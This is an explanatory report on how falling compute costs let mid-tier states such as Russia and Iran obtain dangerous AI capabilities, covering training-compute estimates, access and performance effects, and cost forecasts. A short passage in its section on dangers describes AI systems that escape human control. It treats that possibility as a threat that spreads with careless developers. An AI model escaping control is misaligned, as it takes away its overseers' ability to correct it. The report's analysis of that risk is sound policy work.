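# Falling compute requirements and when mid-tier states can obtain dangerous AI capabilities

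## What compute is, how it is counted, and which states and dangers are in question

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls from year to year, because researchers find training methods that need less compute and because a dollar buys more computing power. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give an example from image recognition in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a program to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

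If costs fall in a similar way for models that can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen, many more actors, including governments, will later be able to obtain capabilities that only a few companies can build at first. Researchers disagree about what this means for a country such as Russia or Iran. Some expect such countries to train their own dangerous models soon. Others think the leading developers will stay ahead and remain the main source of danger. Still others think the ability to train a model matters little, since a state can download or copy a finished one. All of these views depend on estimates of compute, which are less precise than they appear.

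### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer runs text through the network, compares the token the network predicts with the one that comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The first stage, pre-training, repeats this over trillions of tokens. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers then refine the model on chosen examples or reward it for good answers, which takes less compute but much more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds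 of millions of dollars in total.

Inference means running the finished model. A single answer needs very little compute compared with a training run, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, have increased it further. The developer trains a model once, while whoever runs it needs compute for every answer. A state that downloads a model therefore avoids the compute needed for training but still needs enough for inference.

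The unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training runs use so many FLOP that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 1e25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the total FLOP used in a training run.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

Developers often keep the training compute of their models to themselves, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method starts from the design of the model:

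training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, explains where the 6 comes from. When the network makes its prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how to correct the error. For each layer, this backward pass needs two calculations of about the same size as the forward one, one for the layer's own parameters and one to pass the error to the layer before it. These add 4 FLOP. Only "active" parameters count because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts, and the other parameters are not used for that token.

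The formula leaves out some of the computation that long texts require, but the error is usually small. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares this with a detailed count that allows for text length and comes to 4.06e25 FLOP. The formula's figure is about 6% lower.

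The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all, only of the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some calculations cannot begin until others finish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its current database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

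A cluster of 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a processor made for AI work, can do about 1e19 FLOP a second at its peak, or 1e15 per chip. At 35% utilisation, it does 3.5e18 FLOP a second. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3e25 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1e25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The imaginary cluster could do that run in about 70 days, while a cluster of 2,000 chips would take 347 days. Erben and colleagues report that training runs usually last two to four months, and that many people believe none will last more than a year. So a couple of thousand H100s is about the smallest cluster on which anyone would plausibly repeat GPT-4's run operation for operation. A developer with better training methods than OpenAI had then would need fewer chips.

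These estimates depend heavily on the assumed utilisation. Raising it from 20% to 60% in the example, with nothing else changed, raises the answer from 1.7e25 to 5.2e25 FLOP. Where enough is known to use both methods, they agree to within a factor of two. The estimate for GPT-4 is less certain, because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor the hardware, and Epoch AI had to work from second-hand reports. Erben and colleagues repeat one of these, that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. At 3e14 FLOP a second each, 35% utilisation and 100 days, those chips would deliver 2.3e25 FLOP. This matches Epoch's figure, which supports the arithmetic but is hardly independent confirmation, since both calculations rest on the same sort of hearsay. For questions about when states can obtain a capability, an error of two or three times usually moves the date by a year or so without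 overturning the conclusion, though an error of thirty times would overturn it.

### What the count leaves out

A total for the final run also understates what a newcomer needs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) count the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute for generating private artificial training data, but leave out research experiments that only taught the engineers something. A newcomer has to run those experiments or learn their results from someone who did. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes in its forecast that only 40% of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models for release, with the rest going to inference and experiments.

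The guidelines also leave out some compute that matters for states. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the weaker model's total. A distilled model can thus appear to need very little compute because most of its capabilities come from training that someone else has already done.

Compute predicts fairly well how accurately a model will do the task it was trained on, such as guessing the next token. It is harder to predict whether that accuracy will enable the model to write a working cyber attack, and Pilz and colleagues point out that such abilities can appear abruptly while accuracy improves smoothly. Pre-training compute is also a weaker indicator of a model's abilities than it once was. One reason, according to Erben and colleagues, is that reasoning models gain much of their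 strength from extra compute at the time of use.

### Open weights, APIs and the frontier

A trained model is a file of parameters, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and train it further. Some developers publish this file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot recall such a model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that nobody can monitor how they use it.

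Other developers keep the file and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to the model on the developer's computers and receive answers. The developer can refuse or log a request, or close the customer's account. That control matters a lot to a government under sanctions, because it needs the seller's continued consent to use an API but not to run a model it has downloaded. A government can also try to steal a closed model's file, which Pilz and colleagues treat as a real option for a capable intelligence service.

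The frontier means the most capable models at a given date and, by extension, their developers. It moves quickly. In a list Epoch AI compiled up to mid-2025, the largest training run with a numerical estimate was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. A country that can build a GPT-4 today has therefore reached only the frontier of 2023.

### Which states

A mid-tier state is a country with a substantial technology sector and a budget to match, but far less AI compute than the United States or China, where most frontier developers work. The technology and budget criteria exclude countries that would struggle to use ten thousand advanced chips even if they received them for free.

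Many countries fit, including several allies of the United States. Russia and Iran are the main cases because they combine this middling position with hostility to the West, experience in cyber attack, and American sanctions and export controls that bar them from buying advanced AI chips lawfully. Either government could find a few hundred million dollars for a project that it considered vital. Turning that money into chips is the hard part. Calculations of what a training run costs generally assume a buyer who pays market or cloud prices, whereas a sanctioned state may have to buy in small lots through middlemen, at a premium and without the manufacturer's support. A fall in the world price of compute reaches such a buyer late and incompletely. (How many chips the two countries actually have is a separate matter, and the evidence on it is thin.)

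The Gulf states, above all Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, make a useful contrast because they are not at the frontier either, but they have a great deal of money and can buy American chips under licence. If they too fall well short of the leaders, neither poverty nor a chip ban can explain it, and the explanation would have to involve people, data and experience. A small piece of evidence comes from Epoch AI, which found 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated 1e25 FLOP or more of training compute. One is Metabrain, from the Saudi state oil company Aramco, at about 1.1e25 FLOP, or half of GPT-4's. None is Russian or Iranian. Epoch searched the releases of known developers, public leaderboards and popular downloads, so it would have missed a model that a government trained in secret.

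### Which dangers

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could enable mass harm. There is more evidence for cyber attack than for any other such capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the security flaws in real software. It also reports that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

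For biological weapons the evidence is more indirect. Models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. It is hard to assess how much the need for materials, equipment and practical skill still holds people back. Training compute may also be a poor guide to this danger. Pilz and colleagues think most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in large general-purpose models, but they note that AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 1e20 FLOP. A single H100 at 35% utilisation could do that much computation in a little over three days. Every state has enough compute for a model of that size, though predicting the shape of a protein is a long way from making a weapon.

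Systems that escape human control are a different sort of danger, because no government would want one. The risk comes from carelessness or haste, and it grows with the number of developers able to build a sufficiently capable system and the pressure on them to cut corners. The 2026 report, which uses evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems at the time could not yet escape control but were improving in relevant skills such as working autonomously.

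### Reaching a level and keeping up

This debate often confuses whether a state can reach a fixed level of capability, such as a model that can find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software, with whether it can keep up with the leaders. A state can reach that fixed level while still being unable to keep up.

Suppose that a state's largest training run uses 1e24 FLOP and that the state triples this every year. The leaders begin at 2e25 FLOP, twenty times as much, and grow fourfold a year, the lower end of the historical rate of four to five times that Kumar and Manning cite. After three years the state has reached 2.7e25 FLOP, more than GPT-4's training compute, but the leaders have reached 1.3e27 and the gap has widened from 20 times to 47. Someone who cares about a fixed level of compute would call this rapid proliferation, while someone who cares about the lead would see the state falling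 further behind. Better training methods complicate both views because they help small and large developers at once.

Kumar and Manning's forecasts differ greatly depending on whether the compute threshold is fixed or moves with the largest training run. About 30 publicly available models had passed 1e25 FLOP by April 2025. Extending the trends of 2017 to 2023, they expect between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. But if they count only models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. These forecasts do not cover which countries will build the models. They probably also understate how far a fixed *ability* will spread, since the same number of FLOP yields more ability each year.

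For this reason Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced current models, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability over time. A government worried about Iran often needs to track a fixed level, which is harder. A pathogen is no less deadly because a better model exists in California, unless somebody has used that model to prepare a vaccine or a detector. The danger of an attack on a computer network depends more on the gap between the attacker's and defender's models, since the defender may have used a stronger model to find and repair the flaw before the attacker's weaker one finds it.

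## How one efficiency gain helps both small and large developers

When researchers find a way to train a model with half the compute, a developer can build the same model for half the money or spend the same money on a better one. A small developer benefits mostly from the saving, because it may now be able to afford a model that was too expensive before. The leading developers already have that model and can use the new method to build a stronger one. In a short formal model from 2023, published in the 2025 proceedings of the AAAI conference on AI, Pilz and colleagues show how a capability can spread to weaker developers while the leaders stay ahead.

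### From money to performance

A developer first turns money into compute:

b = f_h(i)

Here i is the money spent on training compute, b is the number of FLOP it buys, and f_h is hardware price-performance. Suppose an hour on an H100 costs $2 and the chip runs at 35% of its peak speed. A dollar then buys about 6e17 FLOP, and $50 million buys about 3e25, somewhat more than GPT-4's training took.

The developer then turns compute into performance:

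p = f_a(b)

The function f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency, and p is performance, meaning something one can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next token. Pilz and colleagues assume that the developer has enough training data. Putting the two steps together gives performance as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, better chips provide more FLOP per dollar, and better methods achieve higher performance with the same number of FLOP. So a fixed sum buys higher performance each year, as long as extra compute never makes a model worse.

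Improvements in chips and in algorithms also multiply. According to Pilz and colleagues, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together, those rates would cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year, at least in image recognition.

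### One shift, two effects

When compute efficiency improves, any given level of performance costs less to reach, so more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. The same improvement also lets a developer get a better model for the same amount of money, which is the performance effect.

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading developers, gives an illustrative example. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, the access effect is that the cost of each level of capability halves, so a model that solves 40% costs $5 million and one that solves 60% costs $50 million.

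The same figures also imply the performance effect, though Amodei does not calculate it. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a doubling adds about 6. After the improvement, $10 million buys 46% and $100 million buys 66%. Both developers have better models, and the one with more money is still 20 points ahead.

The gap stays at 20 points only because the curve in this example rises steadily. Near a performance ceiling, where a model can hardly improve at its task, the leader gains little and the others catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will eventually let other developers nearly catch up, even if their budgets grow far more slowly than the leaders'.

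In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips and came close to the best American models on some tasks. Heim and Huang argued in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that DeepSeek's efficiency gains would probably also let companies with larger clusters build more powerful systems. They were replying to many commentators who had concluded that compute mattered less than people had thought. Amodei also expected American and Chinese developers to apply DeepSeek's innovations to training runs costing billions of dollars.

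### An argument first made about data

The idea predates the current debate about compute. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if AI systems could learn from less data. They concluded that many people were only partly right to expect this to help firms with little data compete against firms with a lot of it, and they introduced the access effect and the performance effect to explain why.

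Let f(d) be the performance a system reaches with d training examples, and assume that more examples always improve performance, though eventually by less and less. With a more efficient method, d examples give the performance that previously required a larger number, g(d). Performance with d examples therefore rises from f(d) to f(g(d)), which is the performance effect. Fewer than d examples are now enough to reach the old performance, f(d), which is the access effect. The firm with the most data still leads afterwards, provided everyone can use the new method.

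How far ahead a larger developer stays depends on whether the improvement adds to each firm's data or multiplies it. Tucker and colleagues consider both cases. Suppose one firm has 1 million examples and a rival has 100 million. If a new method is worth an extra million examples to each, the small firm doubles its effective data and the rival gains 1%, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 50. If the method doubles everyone's effective data, the ratio stays at 100. People who say that training costs fall fourfold a year are describing the multiplying case, which leaves the ratio between small and large budgets unchanged.

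Tucker and colleagues were already worried that the access effect could lead to misuse. Their example was a system that could make a fake video of a person from as few as 32 frames of real footage. It would have been far less disruptive if it had needed thousands of hours of footage.

### Three developers and Capability X

Pilz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as a big company that builds AI into its products, can also spend significant sums but do not try to advance the frontier. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small joint projects. Pilz and colleagues do not list states among these examples, but they say that well-resourced actors such as authoritarian states could train models much closer to the frontier than individuals could. A mid-tier state therefore fits best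 as a secondary actor.

A model gains "Capability X" once its performance reaches a certain level, and at first nobody has a model that has reached it. As compute efficiency improves, a large investor's model reaches that level first, then a secondary actor's, and eventually an individual's, without any of them having to spend more than before.

The paper gives no figures for this, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the large investor spends $1 billion on a training run, the secondary actor $50 million and the compute-limited actor $1 million. Capability X costs $1 billion at first, and the cost falls fourfold a year. The table shows this cost at the start of each year. It also shows each budget in year-0 dollars, which is the amount needed to train an equally good model in year 0.

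| Year | Cost of Capability X | $1 billion is worth | $50 million is worth | $1 million is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $50 million | $1 million |
| 1 | $250 million | $4 billion | $200 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $62.5 million | $16 billion | $800 million | $16 million |
| 3 | $15.6 million | $64 billion | $3.2 billion | $64 million |
| 4 | $3.9 million | $256 billion | $12.8 billion | $256 million |
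| 5 | $0.98 million | $1,024 billion | $51.2 billion | $1.02 billion |

The large investor has Capability X immediately. The secondary actor needs the cost to fall twentyfold, which takes about two years and two months. At two years, the cost is still slightly too high, at $62.5 million. The compute-limited actor needs the cost to fall a thousandfold, which takes almost exactly five years.

The general rule is:

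years of waiting = log(first cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If the compute required falls fourfold each year, a developer must wait one year for every factor of four by which its budget falls short. A government with $250 million for a project that costs $1 billion today would wait one year, provided it paid the same prices as everyone else.

By the time the secondary actor has Capability X, the leader, still spending $1 billion, can train a model that would have cost $20 billion at the start. By the time the compute-limited actor has it, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost about $1 trillion. The leader's model does not improve in proportion to these sums. On Amodei's illustrative curve, a twentyfold gain in efficiency adds 26 percentage points.

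How the leader uses that extra performance matters for safety. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's plain-language summary of the paper, adds a more dangerous Capability Y, which the leader has already reached by the time the secondary actor gets X. In the numerical example, Y would have cost $20 billion in year 0. The secondary actor reaches Y two years and two months after X, and by then the leader has advanced further. As long as budgets stay the same, the lag is equal for every capability, because it depends only on the ratio between the two budgets and how fast costs fall.

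Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to many less wealthy groups. They want governments to use this period to prepare defences. If costs fall faster, the period gets shorter, but the secondary actor gets no closer to the leader in performance. When the secondary actor reaches X, the leader's budget buys what $20 billion would have bought in year 0, however fast costs fall.

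### Three simplifying assumptions

Pilz and colleagues make three assumptions to keep the example simple, and they drop each of them later in the paper. They assume that every actor spends the same amount each year, although in practice the leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. They also assume that all actors benefit equally from improvements in compute efficiency, and that each actor can use only the models it has trained itself. The last assumption matters a great deal for how soon a state can obtain a dangerous capability. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, or a spy steals them, the secondary actor gets Capability X that same day instead of waiting two years.

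Developers are also less likely than before to have equal access to improvements. In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and methods behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, which probably gives their teams cheaper and earlier access to them.

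A country under sanctions may miss much of the improvement in hardware. Suppose that better chips contribute a factor of 1.4 to the fourfold yearly fall in cost, and better methods contribute the remaining factor of 2.8. If a state with $50 million learns all the new methods but can never buy more FLOP than it could in year 0, it reaches Capability X after about 2.9 years instead of 2.2. By then the leader's budget buys 54 times as much FLOP as the state's, up from 20 times at the start. Losing access to better chips delays this state by less than nine months, but the leader's advantage in FLOP keeps growing.

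A method that everyone knows may still help some developers more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Many smaller innovations they tested showed no such pattern, but they estimate that most of the progress up to 2023 came from changes whose advantage did grow with scale. Their own test models had at most 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate to large models. If the extrapolation is right, progress has helped large developers more than small ones, and rates measured on large models overstate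 how much developers with small budgets gain.

Distillation saves a weaker developer a lot of compute, but the leader has no stronger model to learn from. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* describes distillation as producing mostly an access effect. According to the same article, DeepSeek's main innovations in V3 should keep working at the largest scales and therefore have a strong performance effect too. What a new technique means for a mid-tier state thus depends partly on whether it would also improve the largest training runs.

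### Why the formal model gives no dates

The equations require only that efficiency rises each year, whether by 1% or a hundredfold. Pilz and colleagues describe their curves as conceptual and make no claim about the slopes. The formal model therefore gives the order in which developers reach Capability X, but not whether the gaps between them last months or decades.

The dates in the example all assume that the compute required falls fourfold each year. If it only halved each year, the secondary actor would wait 4.3 years and the compute-limited actor 10. If it fell tenfold, they would wait 1.3 and 3 years. Published estimates vary even more widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that better methods reduce the compute required by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, compared with an older estimate of about 3. The secondary actor would wait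 2.7 years if the factor were 3 and about nine months if it were 60.

A forecast also needs the capability's initial cost and the state's budget. Errors in these matter less, because the waiting time depends on their logarithms. If the cost falls fourfold each year, overestimating the budget by a factor of three moves the forecast date by less than ten months.

Leading developers can be expected to reach a dangerous capability before small ones only if everyone is building the same kind of model. A small developer that puts its whole budget into a specialised biological model could get there before a leader training a general-purpose one.

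### From performance to capability

It is hard to predict how much compute a capability will first require, because abilities can appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly. Pilz and colleagues place Capability X at a particular level of performance, but their equations don't determine what that level is. They cite earlier research in which language models became able to add three-digit numbers after only a small increase in compute. They also caution that most of these apparent jumps are, on closer inspection, fast but continuous improvements.

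Some arithmetic from Tucker and colleagues helps explain how this can happen. A system that does a task correctly 99% of the time will complete 99 tasks on average before its first error. At 99.9% it will complete 999. Now imagine breaking into a computer network in 500 steps, all of which have to go right. The 99% system would succeed in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, and the 99.9% system in about six out of ten. Measured step by step, its performance has risen by less than one percentage point. (Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which would make the change less abrupt.)

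Until a model passes the threshold, nobody knows what Capability X costs or when to start counting the waiting time. After that, the cost of the leader's model is only an upper limit on the cost of the capability. Developers move from one model to the next in large steps, so the first model with the capability will often be better than it needed to be. If a $250 million model would have been good enough in year 0, the secondary actor in the example waits about 14 months instead of 26.

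The warning can be even shorter because developers do not always notice what their models can do. Pilz and colleagues point out that people may discover some dangerous capabilities only after a model is in wide use. If the leader in the example takes a year to discover that its model has Capability X, a year of the critical period has already passed.

Performance also depends on the compute used to run a model after training. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a trained model keeps improving over a substantial range of inference compute before returns diminish. The equations of Pilz and colleagues include only spending on training. A state whose model falls just short of Capability X might still reach it by letting the model work longer on each problem or try many times, if the state has enough chips.

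## The case that many states will soon be able to train dangerous models

The formal model of Pilz and colleagues doesn't specify how fast costs fall. People who expect dangerous models to spread to many states estimate the rate from past trends, which show a rapid decline. They accept that the first model able to help design a pathogen or shut down a power grid will be very expensive and belong to a large company. But they expect the price of an equally good model to then fall about fourfold a year, so that almost any government can afford one within about five years. In their view, export controls on chips only delay this, because researchers elsewhere can read about training methods or work them out for themselves. The leading developers will have much better models by then, but a state only needs one good enough for the weapon it wants.

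### A thousandfold in five years

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, extends recent trends in chips, algorithms and spending over the next two decades. It starts from an estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $50 million in 2022. The computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years (a factor of 1.39 a year), and the compute a language model needs for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (a factor of 2.69 a year). Together, these trends cut the cost of matching GPT-4 by a factor of about 3.7 a year, so training an equally good model should cost about $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

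At these rates, the price falls by a factor of about 730 over five years, which Scharre rounds to 1,000. The uncertainty in the trends matters more than the rounding. His 95% interval for the halving time is 5.3 to 13 months for algorithms and 1.6 to 2.9 years for chips. The five-year fall would be only 80-fold if both trends run at the slow end and 22,000-fold if both run at the fast end. The range is narrower when measured in time, since a thousandfold fall would take between three and a half and eight years.

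Meanwhile, Scharre projects that the cost of the largest training runs would double about every ten months, reaching $1.5 billion in 2026. Training an equally good model would then cost $30 million by 2029 and $2 million by 2031. He therefore expects that only a handful of companies would train frontier models, but that the ability to match those models would spread rapidly. All of this assumes that the trends hold, which he does not predict.

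Two and a half years later, Scharre's projection for frontier training compute looks roughly right but early. It had the first model passing 1e26 FLOP in early 2024. In the database behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first to do so was Grok-3, in February 2025. The largest model of 2024 in Kumar and Manning's data, GPT-4o, used 3.8e25 FLOP, a sixth of what Scharre projected for that year.

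The other half matters more for mid-tier states and is harder to check. A price of $250,000 in 2026 implies that about 4e23 FLOP is now enough to match GPT-4's performance. That much compute can train an 8-billion-parameter model, small by today's standards, on about 8 trillion tokens. If such a model does match GPT-4, part of its ability may come from distillation from a stronger model, in which case $250,000 is not the full cost. The figure also covers only the final training run. Scharre notes that earlier runs and experiments may have brought GPT-4's total to around $100 million, twice the cost of its final run.

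### What a buyer without new chips pays

Scharre also considers a buyer who can never get a better chip than Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. He has China in mind and assumes that export controls work perfectly. This buyer would pay about $1 billion for a frontier model in 2024, nearly four times the leaders' $280 million, and roughly ten times as much as the leaders by 2027. Keeping up would soon become unaffordable. But the buyer would still benefit from better algorithms, so Scharre concludes that it could match the leaders' models just two to three years later.

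Some of his figures are too optimistic for the buyer. He estimates that better algorithms alone will cut the restricted price of a 2026 frontier model from over $10 billion to around $50 million by 2030. That is a 200-fold drop in four years, but at his own rate algorithms deliver only a 52-fold drop. The $50 million figure is consistent with a fall that also includes better chips, which this buyer cannot get. With algorithms alone, the price would be about $190 million in 2030 and would reach $50 million during 2031. Correcting the mistake delays the date by a little over a year, so his general conclusion still holds.

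The delay of two to three years also depends on a large budget. At Scharre's rate, better algorithms offset a sevenfold penalty in two years and a tenfold one in 2.3 years. The restricted buyer can then match the leader's old model for what the leader originally paid, which is $1.5 billion for a 2026 model. A government with $250 million would wait about 3.7 years.

### How many large models to expect

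If large training runs are becoming affordable, more of them should appear each year. Kumar and Manning forecast this by projecting the total compute that the world will use for AI and then dividing it up. Past training runs suggest that the total grows 6.3-fold a year, while an analysis of chip supply suggests 3.4-fold. They give the lower figure three times the weight and arrive at about 4.1-fold. They lower the share that goes into training models for release from 40% to 30% after 2026, and split this training compute among models of different sizes as developers did between 2017 and 2023. (In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.)

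Their 90% interval for the number of models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is 103 to 306, with a median of 165, based on a thousand simulations with varied inputs. For models above 1e26 FLOP, the interval is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. They tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and all the real counts fell within its 90% intervals, but the test is weak because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

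Epoch AI's own projection starts from the largest training run instead of the world's total. It combines investment in the biggest cluster with chip prices and the length of the run, then uses the historical spread of model sizes to fill in the rest. The medians for models above 1e26 FLOP compare as follows:

| Date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 | about 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 | about 30 |
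| End of 2027 | 47 | about 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 | not stated |
| End of 2029 | not stated | over 200 |

The two forecasts are close at first and then diverge. One likely reason is that Epoch AI assumes the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030, which would require a $200 billion cluster by then. It expects about 60 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 if investment stalls at $30 billion, and over 500 if investment reaches $1 trillion and is spread across more developers. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their early agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

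So far the counts have followed the forecast. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 1e25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-2025 Epoch AI's list had 33, about halfway between 23 and the 45 that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of that year. Only two models had passed 1e26 FLOP by April 2025. A harder test will come at the end of 2026, for which they forecast 77 models above 1e25 FLOP and 24 above 1e26.

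These are counts of models, and a company that trains a new model every year adds to them every year, so the count could pass 165 without including a model from any new country. Epoch AI leaves the number of developers for later research. In its median scenario, only 11 of the models released in 2030 come within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale and cite xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers, but xAI and Inflection are American and Mistral is French.

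Scharre's cost projections show how much these counts may understate the spread of abilities. He projects that a training run of 1e26 FLOP, which cost about $155 million in 2024, will still cost $30 million in 2029, since only better chips make it cheaper. But matching the performance of a model trained with that much compute in 2024 would cost less than $1 million by 2028. A state could therefore acquire the abilities of today's large models with a training run far too small to be counted in either forecast.

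### Whether weapons follow the price

Scharre warns that large models might enable cyber, chemical or biological attacks, but he does not estimate how much compute that would take. Choussat's (2025) LessWrong essay, *How powerful AI gets cheap*, tries to estimate this for biology. He argues that the access effect applies to every capability, from managing spreadsheets to designing weapons. He concludes that weapons capabilities will spread as models get cheaper, and will reach rogue states and terrorists unless governments intervene.

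Choussat's main comparison is with cryptography. For about thirty years after the Second World War, the American government kept a near-monopoly on encryption because it required machines that few others could afford. Researchers published the RSA method in the late 1970s, but consumers had no computers fast enough to run it until the early 1990s. Once they had them, export controls on encryption collapsed. Choussat considers this a lucky case because encryption mostly protects people, whereas he expects AI to favour attackers.

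The history supports his claim that controls weaken as computing gets cheaper, but it fits training less well. People who used RSA ran a finished, published method, which is closer to downloading a model than to building one. *Is the cat out of the bag?*, another LessWrong essay, draws on Scharre's projection but ranks theft, leaks and distillation above cheaper compute as causes of spread.

Choussat's worked example is a model that gives expert scientific advice. He thinks the lack of such advice has held back attackers before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on producing anthrax without realising that its vaccine strain was harmless. To estimate what the model would cost, Choussat uses a method from Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), which estimates how much text a judge would need to tell the model's writing from a human scientist's. The better the model, the more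 text the judge needs. Choussat compares this to detecting a biased coin, which takes about nine flips if it lands heads 90% of the time and over 16,000 if it lands heads 51% of the time. The model counts as equal to the scientist once a whole scientific paper is too short for the judge to tell them apart.

This gives an estimate of 1e35 FLOP, about five billion times GPT-4's training compute. Choussat thinks that a leading company could afford such a run by the early 2030s, and that its price will probably fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade.

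The last claim does not follow from the numbers in Choussat's essay. He assumes a chip that cost $5,000 in 2023. Even if it ran at 1e15 FLOP a second without a pause for five years, a dollar would buy about 3e19 FLOP, and 1e35 FLOP would cost about $3 quadrillion. He caps all future gains at a factor of 250 from hardware and 10,000 from algorithms, or 2.5 million together, which still leaves a price of more than $1 billion. He calls 1e35 FLOP an upper bound, and the real requirement could be much lower, but on these assumptions it would have to be about 250 times lower for the price to reach $5 million. His argument supports a fall in price but gives no usable date.

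A model that writes like an expert may also be of limited use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. A reader of the essay objected that the leaders could use their stronger systems to improve security or sabotage other countries' projects. Choussat replied that this would itself be a huge government intervention, and that he had described only what happens without one.

### Secret methods and missing chips

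Choussat and Scharre both concede that prices fall only for developers who can buy the new chips and learn the new methods. Secrecy about methods matters a lot for Scharre's restricted buyer, who can rely only on better algorithms. If the methods available to this buyer improved half as fast as Scharre assumes, the price of the 2026 frontier model would take almost 11 years to fall from $10 billion to $50 million, instead of a little over five. Published estimates of algorithmic progress already differ by more than a factor of two, with Epoch AI giving a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

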